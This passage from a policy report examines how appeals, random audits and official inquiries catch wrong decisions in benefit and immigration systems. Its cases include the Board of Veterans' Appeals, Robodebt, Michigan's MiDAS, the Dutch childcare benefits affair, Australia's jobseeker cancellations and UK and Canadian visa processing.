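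AI may soon change the number of appeals as well as the decisions. KFF expects new tools to help patients and doctors contest denials and to help insurers avoid administrative mistakes. Like a simpler appeal form, such tools would probably reveal more wrong denials but make overturn rates harder to compare over time.

### A random review that made no difference

The veterans' benefits system shows that selecting cases at random is not enough. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, rules on appeals from veterans whom the department has refused a benefit. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a specialised federal court. For nearly 15 years, the Board also checked a random sample of its judges' draft decisions. Its computer picked 5% to 10% of the drafts, and a team of full-time lawyers read them before the Board issued them. If the lawyers found a legal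 error, they sent the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct it.

This was almost a perfect experiment, because the lawyers read drafts chosen at random. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, using the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the checks had removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have reversed fewer of them. Neither happened to any appreciable extent. With so many cases, even a modest improvement would have been visible.

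In the study, the reviewed decisions were no better than the others. The small share of drafts reviewed would explain why the Board as a whole did not improve, but it can't explain this result.

Ho and colleagues blame the Board's use of the results. The review was meant to correct errors, but it also produced the Board's official accuracy score. Each error the lawyers recorded lowered that score, so a lenient standard helped managers meet their target. The Board regularly reported accuracy above 90%, while the court sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed to it. The two rates are not directly comparable, because veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to take to court, but comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions avoids that problem.

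The study could not measure whether the programme made all judges more careful, in reviewed and unreviewed cases alike, as it could have done because every judge knew that the lawyers might pick any draft. The outcomes also cover only decisions against veterans, because the department cannot appeal to the court when the Board grants a benefit by mistake. If the review stopped wrong grants, these figures would not show it. Still, the programme failed to reduce reversals, which was one of the Board's aims in designing it.

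The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Board's quality assurance again in fiscal year 2024. It still found gaps and recommended changes, so the problems had outlasted the programme that Ho and colleagues studied.

A company that audits its own AI faces much the same temptation. Meta, for instance, publishes precision figures based on samples that its own reviewers label. The figures may still be accurate, and a company needs some such measure to run its systems. But if managers' bonuses or a regulator's approval depended on them, the people who decide what counts as an error would be under pressure to find fewer. The unemployment audits are less exposed to this pressure because investigators must gather new evidence and record a cause for each error under federal definitions, although the investigators are still state employees.

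### The case for quality control over individual hearings

In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued for audits, saying that hearings and appeals could not be relied on to make a mass programme accurate, fair and prompt. At the time, many lawyers saw hearings as the main protection against unfair decisions. The US Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits.

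Few claimants used appeal hearings. People on welfare often lacked the knowledge, money or confidence to challenge an official, and some depended on the goodwill of the office that had refused them. A hearing also corrected only one case. The officials who had made the mistake might never learn of the result, and if they did, they could not tell whether they made the same mistake rarely or every week. Mashaw proposed that agencies regularly sample their decisions, look for patterns in the errors and change their procedures accordingly. On this view, the constitutional guarantee of due process could require an agency to have a working system of quality control as well as hearings.

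The unemployment figures support Mashaw's factual premise, since most of the wrong monetary and nonseparation denials in the pilot were uncorrected when the investigators finished. The Medicare Advantage figures are less clear, because professionals acting for patients seem to find a larger share of the mistakes. So the case for quality control is strongest where people must notice and contest errors on their own, as they usually must with automated decisions about credit, jobs or online accounts.

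People still have good reason to want a hearing, because a random audit will probably never reach their case, as with the Czech photographer's picture. A worker may also have evidence that isn't in any file, such as the real reason for leaving a job. Mashaw did not argue for abolishing hearings, and a right to be heard can matter to people even if it does little to reduce the overall error rate.

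A more troubling objection is that audits can encourage wrong refusals. In the 1970s, federal quality control of AFDC, the main cash welfare programme for families with children, penalised states for paying ineligible people but not for turning away eligible ones. Brodkin and Lipsky (1983), in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy*, argued that local offices responded by demanding more paperwork, which kept out eligible families who could not produce it. The measured error rate could therefore fall while wrong refusals rose.

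For 14 years, the federal government audited unemployment insurance payments at random but did not routinely audit denials. It now audits about 450 denials and between 360 and 480 payments a year in each state. An audit of automated decisions needs the same balance between approvals and denials.

The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), it recommended that agencies which decide cases consider setting up systems to check whether decisions are accurate, timely and consistent. It also said that reviewers should have enough time and expertise, and that agencies should protect the independence of the judges whose work is reviewed. For agencies that cannot review every case, the Conference discusses random sampling, random sampling within particular groups of cases, and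 selecting cases that are likely to contain errors.

How an agency should choose cases to audit depends on what it wants to learn. A plain random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate but may include very few examples of a rare problem. Sampling separately within groups would help find such problems, much as Google's separate samples revealed weak moderation in Maltese. Deliberately selecting cases finds more mistakes per case reviewed, but the resulting percentage is distorted in the same way as one based on appeals, so the agency can't report it as its error rate.

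Agencies must also decide whether to check decisions before or after they take effect. Checking beforehand can spare the person harm, as the veterans' board intended, but it delays the decision. A later check can use evidence that turns up in the meantime, but it may come too late to pay the worker, as in Georgia. The Conference left this choice to agencies. Its recommendations are not binding and do not address private insurers, lenders or platforms.

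## What inquiries into automated welfare systems found

Official inquiries can show what happens inside an agency that keeps losing the same kind of case, because investigators read internal emails and question the officials responsible. Appeal counts and random audits show little of this. Four welfare systems, two in Australia, one in Michigan and one in the Netherlands, each harmed people for about two years or longer before anyone stopped the harm. These cases are more useful for understanding how a mistake can last than for estimating how often modern AI makes mistakes. Most of the software applied fixed rules, but people have to discover and contest an AI decision in much the same way.

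### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients from as far back as 2010–11, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered a whole year. The software divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one.

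Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming anything, then loses the job and claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights with no income. The worker is entitled to all of it. But the software averages the year's income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $175. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 a fortnight and issues a demand for $5,525.

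Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it can also understate a real debt. If a person claimed benefits for half the year while secretly earning $1,000 a fortnight, and earned nothing in the other half, the average would be $500, and the software would find an overpayment of $175 a fortnight instead of $425.

People could avoid a wrong debt by sending in payslips, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. The scheme depended on them to correct its mistakes, first by finding the payslips and then, if that failed, by appealing. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

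Some welfare recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which began to rule against averaging in 2016. Terry Carney, who had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, issued the first of his five such decisions on 8 March 2017. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Carney found that averaging was not strong enough evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that recipients did not have to produce payslips to escape a debt the department had not proved.

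*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a Department of Social Services transcript of a minister's remarks, cites the Commission's count of at least 424 tribunal cases on the issue. If each case concerned a different person, that is about one in 900 of those who wrongly paid. More people must have asked for some kind of review, because they could also ask the department itself to look again, but the total is unclear.

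As the minister pointed out, the department could properly respond to these rulings either by appealing, if it thought the tribunal was wrong, or by changing its policy. It did neither, and instead paid attention only to the result in the individual case while it went on averaging other people's incomes. Carney told the Commission that the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, yet it never appealed a ruling that one of these debts was unenforceable.

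An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier, where the decision would have become public. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of rulings against it, and that staying out of the second tier had shielded the government from bad publicity about the content and number of the decisions. People who won could not know about each other, and people deciding whether to appeal could not look up the earlier rulings.

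The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year, even with a staff of 400. That is a weak excuse, since the workload would be about 33 decisions per employee per year. Reading them all was also unnecessary, because a tally of the reasons for each defeat, or a random sample of a few hundred decisions, would probably have revealed the problem. The manager had also not read legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began, which warned that averaging would be unlawful.

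Litigation in open court ended the scheme. In November 2019, about 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that a debt based on averaging was not valid. In 2020, it settled a class action, reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator.

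Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations in July 2023 aimed to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions. A comment piece in Crikey argues that the Administrative Review Council could have raised the alarm, because its job was to watch how officials applied administrative law. The government had abolished it before Robodebt began, and Australia has since revived it. It is impossible to know whether the council would have acted in time, but its job included looking across cases, which no individual appellant could do.

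### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched claims for signs of fraud and could impose penalties without staff involvement. The agency ended these fully automated penalties in August 2015. It later re-examined all the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. Michigan is therefore one of the few places where researchers can compare the decisions people contested with all of those they didn't.

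*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that appeals had resolved 4,955 cases and that people had not appealed another 62,784. People therefore requested review in about 7% of these cases, although losing meant being officially found to have committed fraud.

| Findings nobody appealed | Number | Share reversed on re-examination |
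|---|---|---|
| The computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer started the case and an investigator took it further | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

That makes about 44,000 wrong findings that nobody had appealed. Even if all 4,955 appealed cases were also wrong, appeals reached only about 10% of the errors.

Many people did not appeal because they did not know about the accusation. Most were no longer claiming benefits, and the system left notices in online accounts that they had stopped checking. The state's Auditor General found that many people never received notice, according to Michigan Public (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that, in 2014, poor notices had kept people from appealing in time.

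Those who did appeal nearly always won. The Auditor General reported that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's appealed decisions in the year to September 2016. Someone who compared the two rates in 2014 would have had good reason to switch the system off.

The 92% overturn rate for MiDAS appeals was fairly close to the 70% error rate among findings that were not appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the overturn rate was about six times the error rate in the random sample. MiDAS errors were so common that even people who did not choose their cases carefully were likely to win.

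The first results looked even worse than the final ones. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had by then re-examined 22,427 computer findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. If those results are part of the final total, about 74% of the remaining computer findings were wrong. The 93% is still the most quoted figure, but it described the first batch and overstated the problem in the others.

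In most of the reversed cases, the computer's finding of fraud was wrong because the person had not intended to cheat, although they had received too much money. In other cases, there may have been no overpayment either. Employers report wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals so far in cases that had involved staff to the averaging of quarterly wages, much the same mistake as in Robodebt. The investigators in those cases had apparently accepted an averaged figure when they could have asked the employer for weekly ones. Cases with an investigator were wrong about half as often as those without, but the two groups may have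 differed from the start, so the investigators may not be the reason.

People outside the agency did much to reveal the scale of the problem. In 2016, the Auditor General published the appeal results and the faults in the notices. The state first re-examined only some of the findings, and Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress, then called for a review of all of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency finished its review in August 2017 and was refunding $20.8 million. Someone accused by the computer in October 2013 could have waited almost four years for a correction without ever knowing how to request one.

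### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Australia and Michigan, most people who reached an independent judge seem to have had a good chance of winning, but Dutch parents often reached one and lost.

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, a statistical model scored applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and officials examined the riskiest ones by hand. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised a score. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents, such as everyone who used a childminding agency suspected of fraud. Officials therefore made the decisions that ruined people, though the model influenced who came under suspicion.

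Those decisions followed a rule called "all or nothing". Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and a parent can prove paying only €800 of the remaining €1,000. The tax office would decide that the parent had not met the conditions and demand back the full €9,000. If it had reduced the allowance in proportion to the proven costs, the parent would have owed €180.

Parents could object to the tax office, go to court, and then appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the parents had not stood a chance for years, and that the cabinet, parliament, the courts and the tax office had all failed, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that the committee criticised judges for concentrating entirely on rules that may have conflicted with the law. The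 committee also found that the tax system had wrongly branded parents as fraudsters in a "mass process", and that parliament kept receiving late, incomplete and incorrect information.

A second inquiry found in 2024 that the Council of State had kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its disastrous consequences became known, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* discusses the October 2019 rulings in which the Council changed course, although the statute had not changed. The Council apologised to parents in 2021. By then, a lawyer for some of the families, several journalists and a few members of parliament had turned the affair into a national scandal.

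Even if all of these parents had objected, most would still have had to repay everything, because the people who heard the objections applied the same rule as the people who made the decisions.

Even the overturn rate would have looked reassuring. The courts upheld the tax office's decisions, and an official could honestly have cited this as evidence that they were correct. When an agency cites a low overturn rate, it is worth asking whether the reviewers were free to reach a different conclusion, and whether anyone outside the agency and the courts had ever tested the rule against the law's purpose.

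The second inquiry's recommendations went beyond better appeals to include more generous legal aid, a larger budget for the data protection authority, more support for members of parliament and more human contact between officials and the public. Legal aid would probably help parents with an argument that a court is prepared to hear, but it would help less while the highest court continues to reject that argument.

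### Australia's cancelled jobseeker payments

Australia's next failure began while people were still waiting for the Royal Commission on Robodebt. It was much smaller, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, has described in unusual detail how each safeguard failed to catch it.

Australians who receive unemployment payments have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, those who repeatedly fail to do so lose one week's payment for the first penalty and two weeks' for the second. The third penalty stops their payment for at least four weeks, and they must apply again. Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the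 payment.

In April 2022, parliament changed the law to say that officials "may" cancel the payment in such cases, instead of "must". Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But nobody changed the software, which went on cancelling the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse.

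The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces this to two teams at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the change in wording from "must" to "may" meant. When Services Australia asked what the change would involve, DEWR replied that it did not expect any process to change.

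By July 2024, the automated system had unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. Officials had looked at every one of these cases before the penalty took effect, but they checked them against the old law.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people at risk of a penalty and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person. Many had been ill or had gone to the wrong place. Officials seem to have taken these investigations seriously, and they caught roughly 4,900 mistaken allegations without anyone having to appeal. However, the conversations did not reveal that the next step was unlawful.

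The agencies' routine checks also missed the legal error. Services Australia had a quality system for finding decisions that the law did not support, but the Ombudsman thinks it was unlikely to flag any of the cancellations because staff believed the law allowed automatic cancellation. DEWR's tests checked whether the software followed its business rules but did not establish whether those rules followed the law. A random audit using the same checklist would have passed all 985 cancellations.

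Anyone who wanted to appeal faced several obstacles. The standard letter gave no detailed reasons for the cancellation and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. It stated that it was a notice of a decision under social security law but did not explain that the person could therefore challenge the decision before a tribunal. In one of four recorded conversations that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the official failed to offer a review. Some of the earlier decisions that led to a penalty could not be reviewed.

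It is unclear how many of the 964 people asked for a review. Those who did probably argued about the missed appointment, because they could not have known that the software skipped a step. A reviewer could have accepted the excuse and restored the payment without noticing the wider fault, so even a successful appeal can leave a systemic error undetected.

Outside lawyers discovered the problem by accident in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July without announcing the pause. The Ombudsman concluded that the department should have acted as soon as it had the draft, and that it had left job seekers to bear the risk. The error lasted almost 27 months from the change in the law to the pause, and for nearly ten of those months the department knew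 that its decisions might be unlawful.

DEWR then reviewed every affected case itself, which review on request usually does not do. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, averaging a little over A$1,400 each. It turned down the other 313, mainly because it thought that a lawful decision would also have gone against them or that it lacked evidence of a loss. Those people could send more information, and 54 had done so. The Ombudsman considered it unfair to make people search for old records because of the agency's mistake.

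The problems extended to other kinds of cancellation. DEWR paused several more, including those for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. It reports that these cancellations and one kind of suspension resumed on 26 October 2026. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the same rules before the pause. The campaign group argues that the department has still not shown that its process is lawful and fair. The penalties for repeated failures remain on hold until the department has added human involvement to key parts of the process. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expects this to happen in early 2027.

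People in the wider group have to apply for compensation. The government is sending invitations in batches to those most likely to qualify, more than 50,000 people according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The invitations should prompt many people to apply who otherwise wouldn't, but the government will not have corrected its mistake for those who don't reply.

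### Whether a won appeal corrects other people's cases

The answers to the same questions look quite different in the four cases, and some of the most basic numbers are missing.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Jobseeker cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 381,000 people wrongly paid | 67,739 fraud findings | Tens of thousands of parents | 985 cancellations |
| Requests for review | Total unclear; at least 424 tribunal cases | About 7% of findings | Total unclear; many objected | Unclear |
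| Result of reviews | Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging | About 92% overturned | Courts upheld the rule until October 2019 | Unclear |
| How long the fault lasted | About four years | 22 months | Many years | Almost 27 months |
| What exposed or ended it | A test case and a class action | An outside audit and a re-examination | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | Lawyers advising on another matter |

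A successful challenge to an unlawful rule can help everyone the agency applied it to, but in Robodebt a first-tier tribunal's ruling settled only the case before it. In Michigan, people who won their appeals had their own fraud findings removed, while roughly 44,000 others had to wait for the re-examination.

Some later rulings did have wider effects. The Federal Court case in 2019 led the Australian government to drop averaging, and the Council of State's change of mind led the Dutch tax office to calculate allowances in proportion. Both decisions were public, came from bodies the governments could not easily ignore, and arrived when carrying on had become politically damaging. It is hard to know how much the judgments would have achieved without that pressure.

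To learn from the cases it loses, an agency needs to record why it lost each one, check whether the same reason applies to other people, and then either appeal or change its practice for all of them. None of this is technically difficult. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the legal charity JUSTICE, says that tribunals frequently overturned decisions by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), but that the department appeared to have no process for finding out why and making changes. The DWP did not make benefit decisions solely by automated means, so the mistakes it failed to learn from involved human decision-makers.

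The Ombudsman found a similar gap in Australia. Private employment services report most of the missed tasks that lead to penalties. In a desk review of their reports from July 2022 to July 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations removed almost one in five. The Ombudsman could not tell how the department used that information. The companies have little reason to stop repeating mistakes they don't know about, and one of the Ombudsman's recommendations is to tell them which of their decisions officials overturn.

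A successful appeal may be less useful for finding other wrong decisions when the AI system learns from data. Once a tribunal had rejected income averaging, the department could have searched its records for every averaged debt. If a learned model wrongly refuses one applicant, the cause may be a combination of details that applies to nobody else, or a pattern that affects thousands. The organisation may need further tests to tell which. It could rerun the model on similar applicants, or have people examine a random sample of them.

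A random audit would have helped in some of these cases but not in others. If Michigan's error rate was already 70% in the first months, a random sample of 100 fraud findings from that period would probably have contained between 61 and 79 errors. Auditors of Robodebt would have found the problem if they had obtained payslips for a sample of debts, much as investigators of unemployment denials collect new evidence. But an audit that checked only whether the software had divided correctly by 26 would have missed it. For the Dutch parents and the Australian job seekers, auditors would have had to re-examine the law itself.

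### Faults that never lead to an inquiry

Governments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so we cannot tell from the four cases how often appeals fail to expose a fault. Suppose an agency loses its first three appeals over a new rule, finds the mistake within a month and repays 200 people. That would not lead to a royal commission and might not even make the news. If this happened a hundred times for every Robodebt, review on request would be a fairly good safeguard with rare but terrible failures, whereas if it hardly ever happened, the four cases would be typical.

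Official accounts of such early corrections would help to settle the question, but agencies have little reason to publish them. The Ombudsman's timeline includes one small example, which is public mainly because the Ombudsman was investigating a more serious problem. In February 2024, DEWR's staff found that an earlier repair to the jobseeker software had introduced an error that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. They found it through a routine check rather than an appeal, and fixed it in April.

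## Evidence from visa and immigration decisions

People who lose a visa may have to leave the country before they can dispute the decision, whereas people who lose a welfare payment can usually stay where they are. Many visa applicants are already abroad when they are refused. They also have little time to request a review. According to *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (2026), by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), a traveller detained at the border has seven days to request a review of a cancelled visa. Applicants have 14 days after being refused permission to stay in the country and 28 days after being refused a visa abroad. In most of these cases, they cannot appeal to a judge.

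All of this probably lowers the share of wrong refusals that anyone challenges. But people who applied to extend a visa before it ran out can usually stay lawfully in the UK until the Home Office, the interior ministry, answers their request for a review, so someone with a hopeless case can gain months by asking. In 2016, the Home Office gave this as its reason for refusing to reconsider whole cases unless the applicant pointed to a specific mistake.

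Human officials made most of the refusals discussed here, but immigration records still make it possible to compare reviewers and to see what happens when software approves, sorts or accuses people.

### An internal reviewer in place of a judge

Before the Immigration Act 2014, people could appeal 17 kinds of decision to the immigration tribunal. The Act cut these to four, which mainly concern asylum, human rights and European law. For many other decisions, the Home Office offers an administrative review, in which a different official checks the refusal for casework errors. Tomlinson and Thomas (2019), in *A Different Tale of Judicial Power*, compared the two routes using figures mostly from 2015–16.

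| | Administrative review | Tribunal appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Another Home Office official | A judge |
| Procedure | On paper | Usually a hearing |
| Question | Did the first official make a casework error? | Is the person entitled to what they asked for? |
| New evidence | Rarely allowed | Usually allowed |
| Average time | 15 days | 230 days |
| Cost to the government | About £80 (estimate) | £707 |
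| Success rate | 18% | 49% |

The Independent reported even lower success rates for reviews, at 8% for 2015/16 and 3.4% for 2016/17. The 8% and the 18% may have been counted differently, but both are far below the tribunal's rate.

The tribunal kept the asylum and human rights cases and reviewers got the rest, so the difference in success rates doesn't prove that reviewers missed errors judges would have caught. A fairer comparison counts only the appeals that succeeded because of casework errors. The Home Office said in 2013 that these errors accounted for 60% of the refusals overturned on appeal. If that share still held, about 29% of all appeals (0.6 × 49%) succeeded because of casework errors. Reviewers who were as good as judges at finding such errors, in a similar mix of cases, would have overturned roughly the same share of the refusals they reviewed, but they overturned far fewer.

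The Home Office had promised to monitor and investigate this gap. ICIBI's *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (2020) found no evidence that it had. The department took a fall in requests as a sign that its decisions had improved. The inspectors thought this possible, but suggested that people might also have stopped asking because reviews were slow, narrow in scope and poor value for money.

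An official evaluation, the Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026), appeared six years later. It estimates that reviews saved taxpayers £182 million over ten years, assuming that every request for a review would otherwise have been an appeal. The department lacked the data to assess the quality of decisions directly, so the estimate includes the money saved on hearings but not the harm to people whose wrong refusals a judge would have reversed.

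### What inspectors found when they reopened the files

Inspectors examined 152 case files for the 2020 report. Reviewers were generally good at catching what the inspectors called objective errors, such as an overlooked document, a misapplied rule or a visa of the wrong length. Reviews were of "little or no value" when the original official had simply not believed the applicant.

Suppose an official refuses a student visa because the applicant gave vague answers about the course. The reviewer reads the same answers and considers only whether the official's conclusion was unreasonable. The applicant may have a good explanation, such as having misunderstood a question, but normally can't submit it as new evidence. Much the same would happen if software scored an applicant's honesty and a reviewer could check only whether the score followed from the file.

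For some decisions, the inspectors favoured mandatory review over a better review on request. For example, officials decided whether people seeking to settle in the UK as victims of domestic violence were telling the truth, and managers routinely checked only a random 2% of those decisions. Given the harm a mistake could do, the inspectors thought a second official should check each decision beforehand.

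For the 2026 report, inspectors looked at 114 randomly selected decisions by the main review unit. They had concerns about the reasoning in only one, although 34 contained spelling mistakes, repetition or unclear wording. But in the unit's own random checks between March 2024 and June 2025, only about 79% of decisions met its standard, against a target of 90%.

As with California's unemployment denials, both results can be right, because the unit can fail a decision for an omission or a weakness in the analysis even if the outcome is correct. The unit corrects the failures it finds before sending the decisions out, but in the first seven months of 2025 its routine checks covered only about 1% of decisions.

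A separate team at Glasgow Airport reviews officers' decisions to cancel visas at the border. It usually answers within about two weeks, but the inspectors found fault with the reasoning in seven of the 11 decisions they examined. Of the 843 border reviews since 2021 that the Home Office lists as upheld or overturned, 141 (17%) went in the traveller's favour. If the reasoning in the small sample is typical, that percentage is weak evidence of how many cancellations were wrong.

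Speed was supposed to be the main advantage of administrative review. Ministers promised an answer within 28 days, and until 2019 the Home Office mostly met that deadline. In 2024 the average wait was 362 days, and by June 2025 more than 28,000 requests were pending.

The delay also affects who asks for a review. A representative of the education sector told the inspectors that students generally avoid a review even when the mistake is obvious, because a new application is more likely to get them to their course on time. They can't do both, since the Home Office treats a review as withdrawn if the person applies again. It does the same if someone in the UK leaves the country or asks for their passport back to travel. The overturn rate may therefore leave out people with strong cases, and some errors are corrected through new applications that nobody counts as corrections.

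Reviews have nevertheless exposed at least one wider fault. The unit noticed that officials were refusing short-term students solely because the students hadn't explained where their money came from, when the officials could have asked. It obtained policy advice and told the teams responsible. The error rate in the unit's reports on these cases fell from 65% to 21% from one quarter to the next. The unit sends such reports every month and discusses them with the original decision-makers every quarter, which is roughly what the Australian department in the Robodebt affair failed to do. The change helped later applicants, but students whom officials had already refused for the same reason, and who had not asked for a review, presumably had to apply again.

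The inspectors' findings could soon matter for asylum seekers too. According to the ICIBI foreword, the government is considering an administrative alternative to the tribunal for some asylum appeals. It would be independent of the Home Office, which would address one old objection to internal review, but independence alone would not let people submit new evidence or explain an answer that an official disbelieved.

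### Reviews under the EU Settlement Scheme

After Brexit, EU citizens living in the UK had to apply to the EU Settlement Scheme to keep their rights. Those with five years' continuous residence could get settled status, which is permanent, and those with less could get pre-settled status. Software searched tax and benefit records for signs that the applicant had lived in the country, and an official then decided the case. The records could have gaps, for instance if the applicant had spent a year caring for a child.

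Under the EU Settlement Scheme, reviewers could consider new evidence and ask for more. Birketts' *Employment and Immigration Law Update* reports that by 12 September 2019, people had requested 451 reviews and the Home Office had decided 325, replacing pre-settled status with settled status in 291 (89.5%). Welsh and Tomlinson report the same rate in *Administrative Review and the EU Settlement Scheme*, having obtained it through information requests.

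New evidence explains some of the difference from other reviews, but perhaps not most of it. Civil Service World's *Two in five EU settlement scheme applicants given pre-settled status* reports that the Home Office refunded the £80 fee in 192 cases and did not refund people who won only because of new evidence. If all the refunds went to people among the 291 whose reviews succeeded, about two-thirds of those reviews corrected an existing error. But some refunds may have gone to people whose requests were invalid, which would lower that share.

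The applicants also had information that the software lacked. Most people know whether they have lived in a country for five years, so those who asked for a review probably had good reason to. This is close to the ideal case in Shavell's theory, in which only people who received wrong decisions appeal. The immigration barrister Colin Yeo asked how many other people were wrongly accepting a bad decision, but that number could not be determined from the reviews.

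Reviews could have corrected only a small share of refusals under the EU Settlement Scheme. The IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, counts 590,744 refusals in *The Evolution and Challenges of the EU Settlement Scheme* (2025). The campaign group the3million (2026) says that nearly 4,000 reviews ended in a grant of status. Even if all of these reversed a refusal, they would equal less than 0.7% of refusals. Tribunal appeals corrected others, and many refusals were no doubt right. But JUSTICE's *Reforming the EU Settlement Scheme* (2024) concluded that officials often refused applications that could have succeeded with little extra effort from the Home Office.

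Taking new evidence slowed the reviews. Those decided in June 2025 had taken an average of 836 days. According to the3million, people waiting for an answer found it hard to work, rent or study, and risked being turned away at the border if they travelled.

The Home Office ended the right to a review for decisions made from 5 October 2023. It argued, in a passage quoted by the3million (2025), that people could still appeal to the tribunal and did not need two remedies. For people who were refused, this replaced review by an official with appeal to a judge, whereas the 2014 Act had done the opposite elsewhere. But people whose applications are rejected as invalid can't appeal, because the Home Office never decides whether they qualify and so there is no refusal to take to the tribunal. IMA counts 223,086 invalid applications. These applicants can apply again or seek judicial review, in which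 a court examines only whether the Home Office acted lawfully.

### Software that approves and software that sorts

Since January 2025, the Home Office has also used software to grant settled status to people who have not applied for it. The software looks for people with pre-settled status whose records show that they have stayed in the UK long enough. The Home Office's *How many Indefinite Leave (Settlement and EUSS settled status) grants* reports 115,770 automated grants, including 78,210 in the year to June 2026. According to the3million's *EU Settlement Scheme Statistics*, 1.25 million people still held pre-settled status at the end of that period.

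This is one of the clearest cases of software deciding immigration status. The system is designed so that a mistake against someone does little immediate harm. Someone who qualifies but is overlooked keeps pre-settled status and can still apply. But the software has not refused them anything, so there is no adverse decision to count or appeal.

Canada has divided visitor visa processing between software and officials since 2018. Its immigration department, IRCC, started with online applications from China and India and extended the system to all applications from abroad in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* and IRCC (2022). The software combines rules written by officers with patterns found in data.

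An applicant must be eligible for the visa, for example by being likely to go home afterwards, and admissible to Canada, which a criminal record might prevent. For routine applications, the model approves eligibility by itself, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of routine applications from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. The model sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess both eligibility and admissibility. The model cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

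The software decides only eligibility, and only in the applicant's favour. Suppose it approves the eligibility of someone who visited Canada lawfully six years ago but now plans to stay and work illegally. The officer finds no criminal record and issues the visa. The visitor won't appeal, and nobody else knows there was a decision to question.

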